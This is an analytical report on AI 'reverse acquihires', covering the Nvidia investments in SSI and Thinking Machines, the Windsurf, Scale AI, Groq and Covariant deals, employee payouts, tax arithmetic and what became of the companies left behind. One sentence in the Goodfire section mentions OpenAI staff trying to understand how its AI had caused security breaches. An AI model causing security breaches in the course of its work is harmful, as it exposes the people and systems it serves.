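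Thinking Machines Lab was still negotiating the new funding round in early September. An early version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* gave its size as at least $1 billion, and many outlets repeated that figure. The Information then revised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, as Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The valuation would be at least $40 billion before the new money. Accel, an existing investor, was in talks to lead the round, and Nvidia would supply roughly half the capital.

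The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, another backer, which had described the round to its own investors. A venture firm has good reason to be accurate with its investors, but it also likes to report that its holdings are rising in value. The round was still under discussion, so the terms could have changed afterwards.

SSI got its money sooner, announcing on July 27, 2026, that Nvidia was making a "substantial" investment that would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI had no product or revenue, and that neither company disclosed the sum. Bloomberg put it at multiple billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language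 model* (2026) reported about $5 billion.

When Gross left in 2025, Sutskever had told his staff that SSI already had the computing power it needed. He explained the change by saying that the research was now worth scaling up. Investors may also have influenced him, as Globes reports that some were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, an SSI investor, said in late August that the company would release its first language model within days. Sutskever made no such promise, and Baker's investment means he is not a neutral source.

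### Does Nvidia's money replace one dependence with another?

Taking Nvidia's money does make the labs dependent on it to some extent, but less than Meta's proposals would have made them dependent on Meta. If Meta had bought SSI, Sutskever would have had to work for Zuckerberg or leave his own company. Nvidia is a minority investor. At SSI's $32 billion valuation, $5 billion would buy about 14% of the company, and Nvidia's part of the Thinking Machines round would be about 6%. Stakes of that size do not let Nvidia force a sale on its own.

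Meta wanted the researchers to work on its own models and had little to gain if they worked elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so it gains from having more independent labs that need large computers. Globes expects SSI to return Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion that way, Nvidia would get the cash back as revenue, less the cost of making the chips, and would still own the shares. A venture fund would get only the shares, so Nvidia can afford to invest at a price that would deter others.

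But SSI now relies heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. SiliconANGLE and Globes both put SSI's total funding at about $7 billion, without making clear whether that includes Nvidia's money. Nvidia has provided around 70% of everything SSI has raised if it does, and about 40% if it doesn't. Sutskever called the choice of Nvidia's newest chips a "big bet". SSI has no revenue, so it will have to raise money again for its next computer, and other investors will then give a lot of weight to whether Nvidia is willing to invest.

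Nvidia has also made several reverse acquihires, including one of Poolside, in which it had held shares for almost two years before the deal. It looked at SSI's unpublished research before investing, so it already knows a lot about what it would be getting. There is no sign that Nvidia wants such a deal with SSI or Thinking Machines, but it would be an obvious buyer if either ran short of money.

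Switching to another supplier would not remove the problem. Sutskever has an alternative in Google, which makes its own AI chips and whose parent company, Alphabet, is an investor in SSI. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power on a large scale. But all three have made reverse acquihires too. A founder who wants to stay at the frontier without selling will probably depend on a company that might want to hire the team.

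### Cognition and Goodfire

Cognition, the coding startup that bought what remained of Windsurf, faced a similar situation in August 2026. *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which has its own AI business, approached Cognition about an acquisition. SpaceX had just completed its purchase of Cursor, a rival coding startup, so it was clearly willing to buy whole companies.

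Cognition did not pursue the approach. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote the same day that the company was "not for sale and we haven't been talking". Bloomberg, however, reported that the two companies were still discussing working together, which might include Cognition using SpaceX's computing capacity. Both accounts can be true if Wu meant only that they had not discussed a sale.

Wu could be blunt because Cognition had raised $1 billion in May at a valuation of $26 billion and was in early talks with investors at $40 billion or more. It also had paying customers, including Mercedes-Benz, while SSI and Thinking Machines had none when Meta approached them. If the computing arrangement went ahead, Cognition would rent capacity from the company it had just turned down.

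Goodfire, a startup that works on interpretability (the study of why AI models behave as they do), is a less clear case. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, has invested in Goodfire.

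The Information reported only that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire. This does not show that Goodfire also refused, because OpenAI may have lost interest or balked at the price. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire might have complicated a sale, since few companies would want a rival to own a supplier they had backed, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have blocked one.

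## Who is paid, and who is left out?

In a reverse acquihire, the buyer pays the people it hires, and the other stockholders depend on what the startup does with the license fee. Investors have at least recovered their money in the deals whose returns are known. Employees' payouts have varied much more. Groq promised even employees who had been there less than a year something for their shares, while recent hires at Windsurf reportedly got nothing from Google's deal.

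### How a license fee reaches people

The license fee is income for the startup, which owes corporate tax on it. The board then decides how much to keep and how much to pay out. A dividend goes to everyone who owns stock on a chosen date, and they keep their shares. In a buyback, the startup buys shares from its stockholders, so those who don't sell own a larger part of the remaining company.

Employees with options can miss out when a reverse acquihire pays stockholders through a dividend. Walker (2025), in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, points out that an option counts as stock only after it vests and its holder exercises it. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer usually pays holders of vested options the price per share minus their exercise price. A dividend goes only to stockholders unless the startup decides to pay option holders something similar. Otherwise, an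 employee with an exercise price of $2 would have to spend $2 a share to collect a dividend of $5 a share, and would need to hear about the dividend in time to exercise.

The startup owes no tax on the pay packages the buyer gives its new hires, and the startup's stockholders have no claim to that pay.

### A $1 billion example

Suppose a buyer will spend $1 billion on a startup. Investors own 40% of the shares, founders own 35%, and employees own 25%, made up of 15% that has vested and 10% that has not. The buyer could purchase the whole company and honor the unvested stock. Or it could spend $500 million on pay packages and $500 million on a license fee, which the startup would distribute to holders of the 90% of shares that have vested.

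| | Full purchase | License and hiring, before tax | License and hiring, after 21% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors (40%) | $400m | $222m | $176m |
| Founders (35%) | $350m | $194m | $154m |
| Employees, vested (15%) | $150m | $83m | $66m |
| Employees, unvested (10%) | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| Pay packages for the hired group | – | $500m | $500m |
| Federal corporate tax | – | – | $105m |

The founders are probably in the hired group too. To do as well before tax as they would in a full purchase, they need $156 million of the $500 million in pay packages, or less than a third. An employee with vested shares and no job offer gets no pay package to make up the difference.

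The example assumes that the founders' shares have fully vested, employees' options cost almost nothing to exercise, and the startup keeps none of the fee. It also assumes that the investors put in less than $400 million, so they would give up their liquidation preference in a full purchase, and that no preference applies to the license fee. The figures leave out the remaining company's value, which could be substantial if it still has customers.

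The last column assumes that the startup pays 21% federal tax on the whole fee. A startup that has been losing money would owe less, because US law lets it use past losses to offset up to 80% of a year's taxable income. With at least $400 million of usable losses, it would pay tax on only $100 million. Its tax would be $21 million instead of $105 million, and the investors would get about $213 million.

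A purchase of the startup's shares creates no such tax for the company. The sellers pay tax on their gains, as stockholders do on a dividend. At the top federal rates, ignoring state tax and special reliefs, a founder would keep about 76 cents of each dollar from selling shares. The founder would keep about 60 cents of each dollar that the startup received as a license fee and then distributed as a dividend, and about 61 cents of each dollar of pay. Tax therefore gives founders a reason to prefer a full purchase, but little reason to prefer pay to a license fee.

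### What investors got back

Inflection's investors reportedly received between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money. The newsletter that Hutchinson cites gives 1.5 times for the $225 million Series A round and 1.1 times for the $1.3 billion Series B, which averages about 1.16 times across the two rounds. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) quotes a Reuters source who mentioned only the higher figure, for Greylock, Dragoneer and some others. If both accounts are right, the Reuters source was describing the early investors, who had supplied only about 15% of the money.

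The Series B investors had put their money in only nine months earlier, so their 10% profit came to about 14% a year. The Series A investors earned about 25% a year. Either return is acceptable to a venture fund, but Inflection's backers had once hoped the company might be worth $1 trillion.

Those multiples also suggest that Inflection did not pay the same amount on every share. If it had, Series B investors would have paid only about 36% more per share than Series A investors did a year before, which seems too small a rise for a startup that raised $1.3 billion in the AI boom. More likely, Inflection negotiated a separate return for each group, which it had more freedom to do because the deal was not formally a sale.

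Adept's investors got their $414 million back. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, a critique by a venture firm, puts Amazon's license fee at about $25 million. If that is right, most of the repayment presumably came from Adept's unspent cash. Founder Collective found no public sign that Adept's employees received meaningful payouts, which is to be expected if all the available money went to repaying investors.

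It also says Inflection's employees probably received nothing, because of the startup's earlier $4 billion valuation. That is a guess based on shaky reasoning. Common stockholders could have been left with nothing because of the liquidation preference, which was probably about $1.5 billion, not because of the valuation.

Character.AI's reported return of about 2.5 times is the best of the 2024 deals, but that figure comes from the same newsletter as the Inflection figures, and Hutchinson calls the investors' returns unclear. For Enfabrica, she reports only that investors and less important employees shared part of the license fee. Enfabrica had raised about $260 million, so 29% of Nvidia's $900 million would have covered that sum, but nobody has published how Nvidia divided the $900 million between the fee and the pay packages.

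Hutchinson expects late investors to do worst in these deals because they paid the most for their shares. Inflection fits that pattern, but Groq does not. Groq raised money in the fall of 2025 at a valuation of nearly $7 billion, and within months Nvidia agreed to a deal worth about $20 billion. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports, from sources close to the deal, that most stockholders would receive payments based on the $20 billion figure, which would nearly triple the newest investors' money. Late investors do badly when the fee is low compared with the last valuation. They would also do badly in a full purchase at a low price, though a preference would protect them there.

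### What Windsurf's employees received

Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) describes the $2.4 billion as the price of both the people and the licensing rights. According to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*, a research profile that uses Windsurf's former name, about half went to investors and half to pay packages for the team Google hired. The even split is plausible, but Sacra compiled the profile from other sources, so it is weak evidence on its own. Several other accounts treat the entire sum as a license fee. The difference matters a lot to stockholders because they share only the fee.

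It was unclear from news of the deal what would happen to the roughly 250 employees Google had not hired. Walker first asked whether they would share in the payout. A day later, he wrote in *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* (2025) that employees with vested shares apparently would. He still could not say what would happen to unvested stock, or to people who had not reached their one-year cliff.

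The cliff is a standard part of employee stock grants. Nothing vests during the first year, and then a quarter of a four-year grant vests at once. Someone who has worked at a startup for eleven months has no vested stock, even if the company has become much more valuable. Walker believed most of Windsurf's staff had not reached their cliff. Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted* says employees who had joined within the last year reportedly received nothing from Google's deal.

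Vested shares did not guarantee a good payout either. Prem Qu Nair, Windsurf's second employee, had worked there for more than three and a half years. According to Business Today (2025), he said he received only 1% of what his vested shares would have been worth at the time of the deal. Nair had a place at Google DeepMind as part of the deal but joined Cognition instead, and he described an offer that would expire the same day. Perhaps most of his payout depended on taking the job. He declined to give details for legal reasons, so his account is hard to check.

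Cognition treated the remaining staff better when it bought the company three days after Google's announcement. According to Analytics India Magazine, Cognition said all Windsurf employees would share in the proceeds and that it would waive their cliffs and accelerate their vesting. Waiving the cliff lets someone who has worked for six months keep an eighth of a four-year grant instead of nothing. Acceleration makes stock vest sooner than scheduled. The Decoder adds that employees with equity would get early payouts, while others would receive ownership stakes.

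These promises from Cognition don't establish how much anyone received. A stake in Cognition was also riskier than cash. It may have turned out very well, since investors valued the company at $26 billion in May 2026, but employees could not have known that in July 2025.

### Scale AI, Groq, Poolside and Character.AI

At Scale AI, much of the benefit went to everyone who already owned stock. Weinberg reported before the deal was final that Meta would send its $14.8 billion to these stockholders, including current and former employees, who would also keep their shares. If Scale divided the cash by shareholding, an employee with 0.01% of the company would have received about $1.5 million and kept a stake of roughly 0.005%. The money a company raises by selling new shares is not taxable income, so this structure should also avoid the corporate tax that a license fee would incur.

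Scale employees without vested shares may have missed the payout. Founder Collective says it heard "through the grapevine" that recent hires received nothing. This claim is a rumor, but ordinary vesting terms would produce the same result.

Groq's terms were the most generous reported for ordinary employees. According to Axios, about 90% of the staff were joining Nvidia and would receive cash for their vested shares. Nvidia would replace their unvested shares, at the $20 billion valuation, with its own stock, which would vest over time. About 50 of them would get their entire packages in cash at once. Employees who stayed at Groq would receive cash for their vested shares and a package that gave them a stake in the remaining company. Groq dropped the one-year vesting cliff for both groups.

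Groq planned to pay stockholders about 85% of the money up front, another 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year.

Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, the two stockholders suing over Groq's deal with Nvidia, are former Groq engineers. According to *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (Kwon, 2026), they allege that about $17 billion went to Groq as a license fee, which created a tax bill, and that about $3 billion in Nvidia stock went to certain executives and employees. They say common stockholders lost billions of dollars. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal gave its investors and employees considerable value.

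Before tax, the complaint is consistent with the terms Axios reported. If the $3 billion in Nvidia stock replaced unvested shares at a $20 billion valuation, those shares were 15% of the company, and the other 85% were worth $17 billion. But a 21% tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion, and the remaining $13.4 billion would pay stockholders as though Groq were worth only $15.8 billion. Groq's past losses would lower the tax, but probably not by much. If it had lost all $3.3 billion it ever raised and could deduct the full amount, it would save about $700 million. Stockholders could have received the full value only if the tax was paid with other money, such as Groq's existing cash.

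The tax complaint is therefore plausible. A merger would have avoided that cost but required antitrust clearance, and the suit does not establish that Nvidia would have paid $20 billion after a long review.

Nobody has reported what the 109 people with offers from Nvidia will receive for their Poolside stock, and the startup may take until the end of 2027 to pay out its fee, according to The Next Web. The delay could matter because many option plans give people who leave about 90 days to exercise vested options. An engineer who moved to Nvidia in 2026 and let the options lapse would miss a dividend in 2027.

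According to Founder Collective, Character.AI used license money from its deal to buy out investors, and gave the employees who stayed cash and equity. Those employees now control the company. A startup with a working product can offer its remaining staff similar terms, but the equity is only worth what the product can earn without the founders.

| Deal | Vested stock | Unvested stock | Hired within the last year |
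|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, from Google | Reportedly a payout, but Nair says he got 1% | Unclear | Reportedly nothing |
| Windsurf, from Cognition | Early payout | Accelerated vesting | Cliff waived |
| Scale AI | Share of Meta's cash | Not reported | Nothing, by rumor |
| Groq | Cash | Nvidia stock for those who moved | Cliff dropped |
| Character.AI | Cash and new equity for those who stayed | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
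| Poolside | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Do these deals break a bargain with employees?

Startup employees often accept a lower salary and a high risk of failure in return for stock, and they expect the founders to look after them if the company succeeds. Garfinkle (2025), in *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees*, calls this a social contract and quotes several founders and investors who thought Windsurf had broken it. Spenser Skates, chief executive of the software company Amplitude, compared the deal to a captain abandoning a sinking ship.

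Employees left behind by a reverse acquihire may receive what their contracts promised, but the stock is worth far less. Unvested stock is payment for work not yet done, and an ordinary buyer rarely pays it all out in cash on the first day. But an ordinary buyer often replaces it with its own stock, which employees who stay can go on earning. After a reverse acquihire, they go on earning shares in a company that has lost its founders and paid out much of its money.

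Hutchinson argues that these deals are in many ways more efficient than acquihires because the buyer does not have to pay people who are not central to the transaction. That may be true of the deal itself, but it doesn't account for the earlier stage when a startup has to persuade its hundredth employee to take stock instead of salary. If engineers come to expect that the founders will leave without them, they will ask for more cash, which young companies have little of.

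Windsurf's defenders also pointed out that Google's deal left cash in the company. Walker wondered whether the remaining staff might divide the money and close the business. Every $100 million split among 250 people would have come to $400,000 each. But the cash belonged to the company, not its employees. The investors and founders would have taken most of any further dividend unless they had given up their shares, and paying out the cash would have left nothing to run the business with. The money probably helped the staff indirectly, because it made Windsurf more attractive to Cognition and may have covered part of what Cognition gave them.

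Windsurf's employees did reasonably well in the end because a second buyer, Cognition, appeared over a weekend and chose to include everyone. Cognition had a business reason to be generous, since it wanted the staff to stay. The employees' outcome is therefore a weaker defense of Google's deal. No second buyer appeared for Adept, which still had customers testing its product.

Some startups would have failed without a reverse acquihire. Founder Collective accepts that such a deal may be the best outcome for a struggling company, and does not want regulators to ban these deals. This argument fits Adept better than Windsurf, because OpenAI had recently been willing to pay about $3 billion for the whole of Windsurf.

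The Groq deal is the best evidence that the complaint is about particular deals rather than the legal structure. Nvidia used a license and individual job offers, much as Google did, but still included unvested stock and recent hires. The deal came five months after the outcry over Windsurf, which Yohei Nakajima, an investor whom Garfinkle quotes, had hoped would lead to better standards. Groq's terms are at least consistent with that. But Nvidia was paying nearly three times Groq's last valuation and wanted nearly all of its staff. A buyer with less money that wanted only ten people would have much less reason to be generous.

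It is hard to estimate how many people these deals have left behind. Founder Collective counts about 150 across the deals of 2024 and 2025, which must be too low, since Windsurf alone had about 250.

### What an employee can ask for in advance

Walker notes that many stock agreements speed up vesting when another company acquires the startup. Founders and executives are more likely than junior staff to have such a clause. It usually would not apply to a reverse acquihire, because the deal is deliberately not an acquisition. The new charter clauses that some investors want would not necessarily help either, because they protect preferred stock.

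An employee could ask for a broader trigger, such as one that accelerates vesting if the startup licenses its core technology to a company that hires the chief executive, or more than half of the engineers, within a year. Founder Collective proposes tying vesting to license deals above a certain size, or giving employees a share of the license revenue.

Acceleration divides the same fee among more people. In the $1 billion example, vesting all the employees' stock would give $50 million before tax to the holders of the unvested 10%. The investors would receive $200 million instead of $222 million, the founders $175 million instead of $194 million, and the employees with vested stock $75 million instead of $83 million. The investors and founders would have some reason to refuse, though the founders could easily make up their $19 million loss from their pay packages.

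The effect on one person can be large. Suppose an employee at the same startup has a 0.1% grant and has worked there for eleven months. Under a normal cliff, she would receive nothing. If the startup waived the cliff, 11/48 of her grant would have vested, and her share of the fee would be about $127,000. If everyone's stock vested in full, she would receive $500,000.

Some smaller requests are easier to grant because they cost the startup little unless a deal happens:

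- a payment on vested options equal to any large dividend on the stock
- several years, instead of 90 days, to exercise vested options after leaving
- a waiver of the cliff if the founders leave for a company that licenses the technology.

Employees should also ask how many shares the startup has issued and how much its investors have put in. Without those figures, they cannot work out what a grant would be worth in any kind of sale. Skates advises asking the founders directly, "Are you going to leave?" The answer would not be binding, but a founder who had promised the staff they would stay would find it more embarrassing to leave.

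Henry Shi, co-founder of Super.com, told Garfinkle that early employees may not have the bargaining power to get better terms. He is probably right about most of them. The engineers a startup most wants to hire could insist on better terms, but they are also the ones a buyer is most likely to hire. For the others, the best chance is probably a rule in the company's stock plan that covers everyone. Founders could adopt it early, while they are still competing for staff and have no offer from a buyer to consider.

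## What becomes of the company left behind and of the people who moved?

Most of the companies left behind are still in business, but they have largely stopped developing the technology that attracted the buyer. They now serve customers with their existing technology or with other companies' models and chips. Two of the best-known founders who moved in 2024, Noam Shazeer and David Luan, have already left the companies that hired them.

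### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

As soon as Microsoft hired its staff, Inflection moved from a consumer chatbot to custom AI for businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White. In November 2024, White said the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. It had little choice, since almost everyone who could have trained one now worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's license to resell Inflection's existing models also made the new business harder, because customers who wanted those models could get them from a much larger supplier.

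Adept promoted its head of engineering, Zach Brock, to chief executive and built agents on its existing models. Sherwood News cites a report in The Verge that Amazon hired close to 66% of Adept's staff, while Supply Chain Digest (2024) puts the share at about a third. Perhaps someone confused the share that left with the share that stayed. Luan took four other co-founders with him, so Adept lost most of its leadership whichever figure is right.

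Character.AI kept most of its staff and a chatbot with millions of users. In October 2024 its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said the company had stopped competing to build large language models because training them had become so expensive. It now adapts open models from other developers. Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, became chief executive in June 2025, and the company's main troubles since then have been lawsuits and restrictions on users under 18.

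The change of models probably hurt Character.AI less than it would have hurt Adept. People use its chatbot for the characters, and few care who trained the model. But the company now depends on other developers continuing to release good models for free.

### Scale AI's customers

Scale AI's main problem was Meta's stake in it. Scale sells training data to AI labs, and a lab that orders data reveals what its models are bad at. After Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with it. The next month Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff.

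Hutchinson thinks a large stake protects investors, but it can also drive customers away. If Meta had hired Alexandr Wang without buying shares, its rivals would have had less reason to worry about who owned their supplier.

Jason Droege was Scale's interim chief executive for about a year. In July 2026 the company appointed Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment as a turn towards business customers.

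Scale AI made more cuts in December 2026, this time in the team that supplies data to the leading labs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that the company confirmed it had eliminated some roles, but the figure of "dozens" comes from one unnamed person. Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs whose models the team helps to improve, so those two may have reduced their orders in 2025 without stopping them.

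### Windsurf under Cognition

Cognition bought Windsurf on July 14, 2025, three days after Google's announcement. It got the product, the brand, the code and the roughly 250 employees Google had not hired. Cognition said Windsurf had more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue.

The price Cognition paid for Windsurf is uncertain. AllMind AI puts it at $250 million, but that figure comes from a summary of other coverage, so it is weak evidence. If the figure is right, Google and Cognition together paid about $2.65 billion for what OpenAI had been willing to buy for roughly $3 billion. Google's deal also left cash in Windsurf, so Cognition's net cost may have been lower.

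Three weeks after the purchase, Cognition laid off about 30 of the Windsurf employees and offered the other 200 or so a buyout worth nine months' pay. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, told them to expect to work more than 80 hours a week if they stayed. Employees whose stock had just vested early could leave without losing it.

Windsurf's product did better than its team. In October 2025 Cognition released a new coding model, SWE-1.5, for use in Windsurf, so development continued there, though it had stopped at Inflection and Character.AI. Cognition's valuation rose from about $10 billion in September 2025 to $26 billion in May 2026. Some of that increase presumably came from Windsurf's customers, but Cognition also sells its own coding agent, Devin, and no published figures separate the two products' contributions.

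### Groq after the $20 billion license

Nvidia hired about 90% of Groq's staff, a larger share than Amazon took from Adept. Yet Groq has raised more money since its deal than any other company left behind. It still had its data centers, where customers pay to run trained AI models on Groq's chips.

Groq named Simon Edwards chief executive when the deal was announced, according to IEEE ComSoc. By August 2026, a co-founder, Doug Wightman, held the job, according to *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026). Groq had changed chief executives twice in eight months, counting the departure of its founder, Jonathan Ross.

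Groq raised $650 million in June 2026 and announced another $350 million in August, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, down from $6.9 billion in September 2025. The $3.5 billion includes the $1 billion of new money, so the business Nvidia left behind was worth about $2.5 billion without it.

Even that figure is not an independent valuation, because the investment firm Disruptive, whose founder Alex Davis is Groq's executive chairman, led the August round and co-led the June one. Dina writes that Nvidia joined the August round, but Groq (2026) described Nvidia's participation only as "planned" and said the round was subject to closing conditions.

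Groq had spent years designing chips to compete with Nvidia's, but in August it announced that it was offering customers clusters of Nvidia hardware, which Nvidia has certified it to operate. It also called the funding round a Series A, the name for a startup's first large round, although it had raised billions of dollars before the deal. Its capacity is 54 megawatts, and it expects more than 200 in 2027.

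In November, Davis was discussing another funding round that would value Groq at $8 billion before the new investment, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Groq Executive Chairman Pitches $8 Billion Pre-Money Series B Valuation* (2026). At that price, the remaining company would be worth more than all of Groq was before Nvidia took most of its engineers. But this is only Davis's asking price. He proposed it while shares of similar data center companies were falling, and Groq would need to almost quadruple its capacity to meet its own forecast.

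### What is "non-exclusive" worth?

Keeping the technology has helped some of the companies left behind. Groq still runs its chips, and Cognition could buy a working product because Windsurf still owned the code. If Google had taken an exclusive license, Cognition would have had much less to buy.

Hutchinson argues that licensing the technology to a second company is much harder once the people who developed it have left. Nvidia, the first licensee, also has a head start. Dina (2026) reports in *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* that Nvidia launched a product based on Groq's designs, the Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026, three months after the deal. Any other chipmaker that licensed the designs would have to compete with Nvidia's version, which Groq's former engineers can keep improving.

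Suppose a startup could license its models to a second company for $100 million on the day its founders leave. If the models lose half their value every six months and the startup needs a year to find a customer, it will get $25 million. A startup that still had its researchers could offer that customer a newer model.

The contract may also limit what the startup can sell. This is the main allegation in a whistleblower complaint about Amazon's August 2024 deal with Covariant, which makes AI software for warehouse robots. Amazon hired three of Covariant's founders and about a quarter of its staff, and took what it described as a non-exclusive license. Covariant's chief operating officer, Ted Stinson, became its chief executive. One co-founder, Tianhao Zhang, stayed, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*. Amazon said Covariant would continue to serve its dozens of customers.

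In 2025, The Washington Post obtained a whistleblower complaint about Amazon's licensing deal with Covariant. *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, a summary of the Post's article, says that Amazon paid $380 million and that the terms restricted Covariant's ability to sell its technology to other companies. The complaint argued that this left Covariant a "zombie" company with limited prospects. It also called the deal an acquisition in disguise, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025).

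Amazon defended the deal as legal, and its side denied that it limited Covariant's ability to compete. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint, which does not mean it found the complaint to be right. Only the contract, which neither company has published, would settle the question.

The alleged restriction would be valuable to Amazon because Covariant's natural customers, warehouse operators, include retailers that compete with Amazon. It would also matter to Covariant's investors, who could argue that a license with tight enough limits on other customers was effectively exclusive. Under many charters, an exclusive license might have entitled them to a vote and their liquidation preference.

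### The founders' next jobs

Mustafa Suleyman's job has moved away from the consumer products that Microsoft hired him to run. In November 2025 he announced a new team to work on superintelligence, although a year earlier he had planned to leave the largest models to OpenAI. By June 2026 another executive, Jacob Andreou, was leading the work to retool Copilot (Herrera, 2026, *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*).

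Luan ran a research lab for Amazon in San Francisco and left in early 2026, less than two years after the Adept deal. Amazon put Pieter Abbeel, who came from Covariant, in charge of its research on frontier models in December 2025.

Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and left for OpenAI in 2026 after about two years. Gemini improved greatly in that time, and Google's $2.7 billion also paid for the license and other employees, so the money was not wasted. But Google now has to compete with him, and avoiding such competition is one reason buyers pay for these deals.

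Those who moved in 2025 have had less time to leave their new employers. Varun Mohan went to Google DeepMind, where he worked on Antigravity, a coding tool that competes directly with Windsurf. Google released it in November 2025. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, moved another 7,000 employees, and carried out a major reorganization of its AI research division.

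| Founder | Startup | Hired by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection | Microsoft, Mar 2024 | Started a superintelligence team; Andreou leads Copilot |
| David Luan | Adept | Amazon, Jun 2024 | Left in early 2026 |
| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI | Google, Aug 2024 | Left for OpenAI in 2026 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Covariant | Amazon, Aug 2024 | Took over frontier model research in Dec 2025 |
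| Alexandr Wang | Scale AI | Meta, Jun 2025 | Became chief AI officer |
| Varun Mohan | Windsurf | Google, Jul 2025 | Worked on Antigravity |

### How long do acquired employees usually stay?

Employees who join a company through an acquisition leave much faster than ordinary recruits. The most detailed evidence is in *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020), which uses US Census records of workers' employers and pay. Kim identified 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011 of high-tech startups less than ten years old. He compared 230,000 employees of those startups with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly in the same year, and matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

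In their first year, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of comparable recruits. The gap later narrowed, which suggests that people who are a poor fit find out quickly. High earners were especially likely to leave.

Kim's explanation is that acquired employees did not choose their new employer. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each company was by how often its former staff had gone on to join startups. Acquired employees were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year if their startup scored higher than the buyer. The same mismatch made no significant difference to ordinary recruits, who had presumably known what the company was like when they joined.

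The Census records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim tried to limit the problem by excluding people who stayed less than two quarters, and he found that departing employees in both groups were about equally likely to become unemployed. Still, some of the 34% were probably laid off.

Ng and Stuart (2022) reached a similar result in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, which used more than 30 million résumés and covered two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. The pattern was strongest among the people an AI buyer wants most. The difference was largest for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in critical roles such as executive and technical jobs.

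Both studies cover ordinary acquisitions, which differ from reverse acquihires in ways that should affect how long people stay. In a reverse acquihire, each engineer decides whether to accept the job, so the main reason Kim (2024) gives for early departures in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* is weaker. The founders usually move too, and Kim found a smaller gap where the founding team remained intact. But he also found a smaller gap where the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit, and buyers in reverse acquihires have often put the new staff to work on their own models.

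The founders' careers don't show which effect is stronger. Suleyman, Luan and Shazeer all stayed for more than a year, but three people are too few to tell Kim's two departure rates apart. If each had a 34% chance of leaving in the first year, the chance that all three stayed would be 29%. At the 12% rate for ordinary recruits, it would be 68%. Kim's main sample also leaves out founders. Founders have a reason to stay past the first year that most of the employees Kim studied lacked, because their large stock awards vest over several years.

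### Is there a pattern?

None of the remaining companies is known to have kept developing its original technology at the frontier on its own. They differ in most other respects.

| Remaining company | Share of staff the buyer hired | What it had left | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Almost all | Existing models | Custom AI for businesses |
| Adept | About a third or two-thirds | Existing models, customers testing the product | Agents on those models |
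| Character.AI | A minority | Chatbot with millions of users | Adapted other developers' models |
| Covariant | About a quarter | Dozens of customers | Continued to serve them |
| Scale AI | Wang and some colleagues | Data business | Turned to business customers |
| Windsurf | Founders and some engineers | Product, customers and about 250 staff | Sold to Cognition |
| Groq | About 90% | Data centers | Became a cloud company |

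A company's fate seems to depend more on what it had left than on how many people it lost. Groq lost nearly everyone but still raised $1 billion, because investors will pay for data centers regardless of who designed the chips. Windsurf had revenue and found a buyer in a weekend. Inflection and Adept were left mainly with their models, which lose value quickly. "Zombie company" is a fair description of a startup in that position, but not of Groq or Windsurf.

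It is less clear that the deals caused the change of direction. Adept and Character.AI both said at the time that training their own models cost too much, so they might have stopped even if their founders had stayed. Poolside should be a better test in time, because its founders stayed and it has $1 billion of new money from Nvidia. If it also gives up building its own models, the most likely reason will be the loss of the 109 people Nvidia wanted.

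## What becomes of a lab's stated safety mission?

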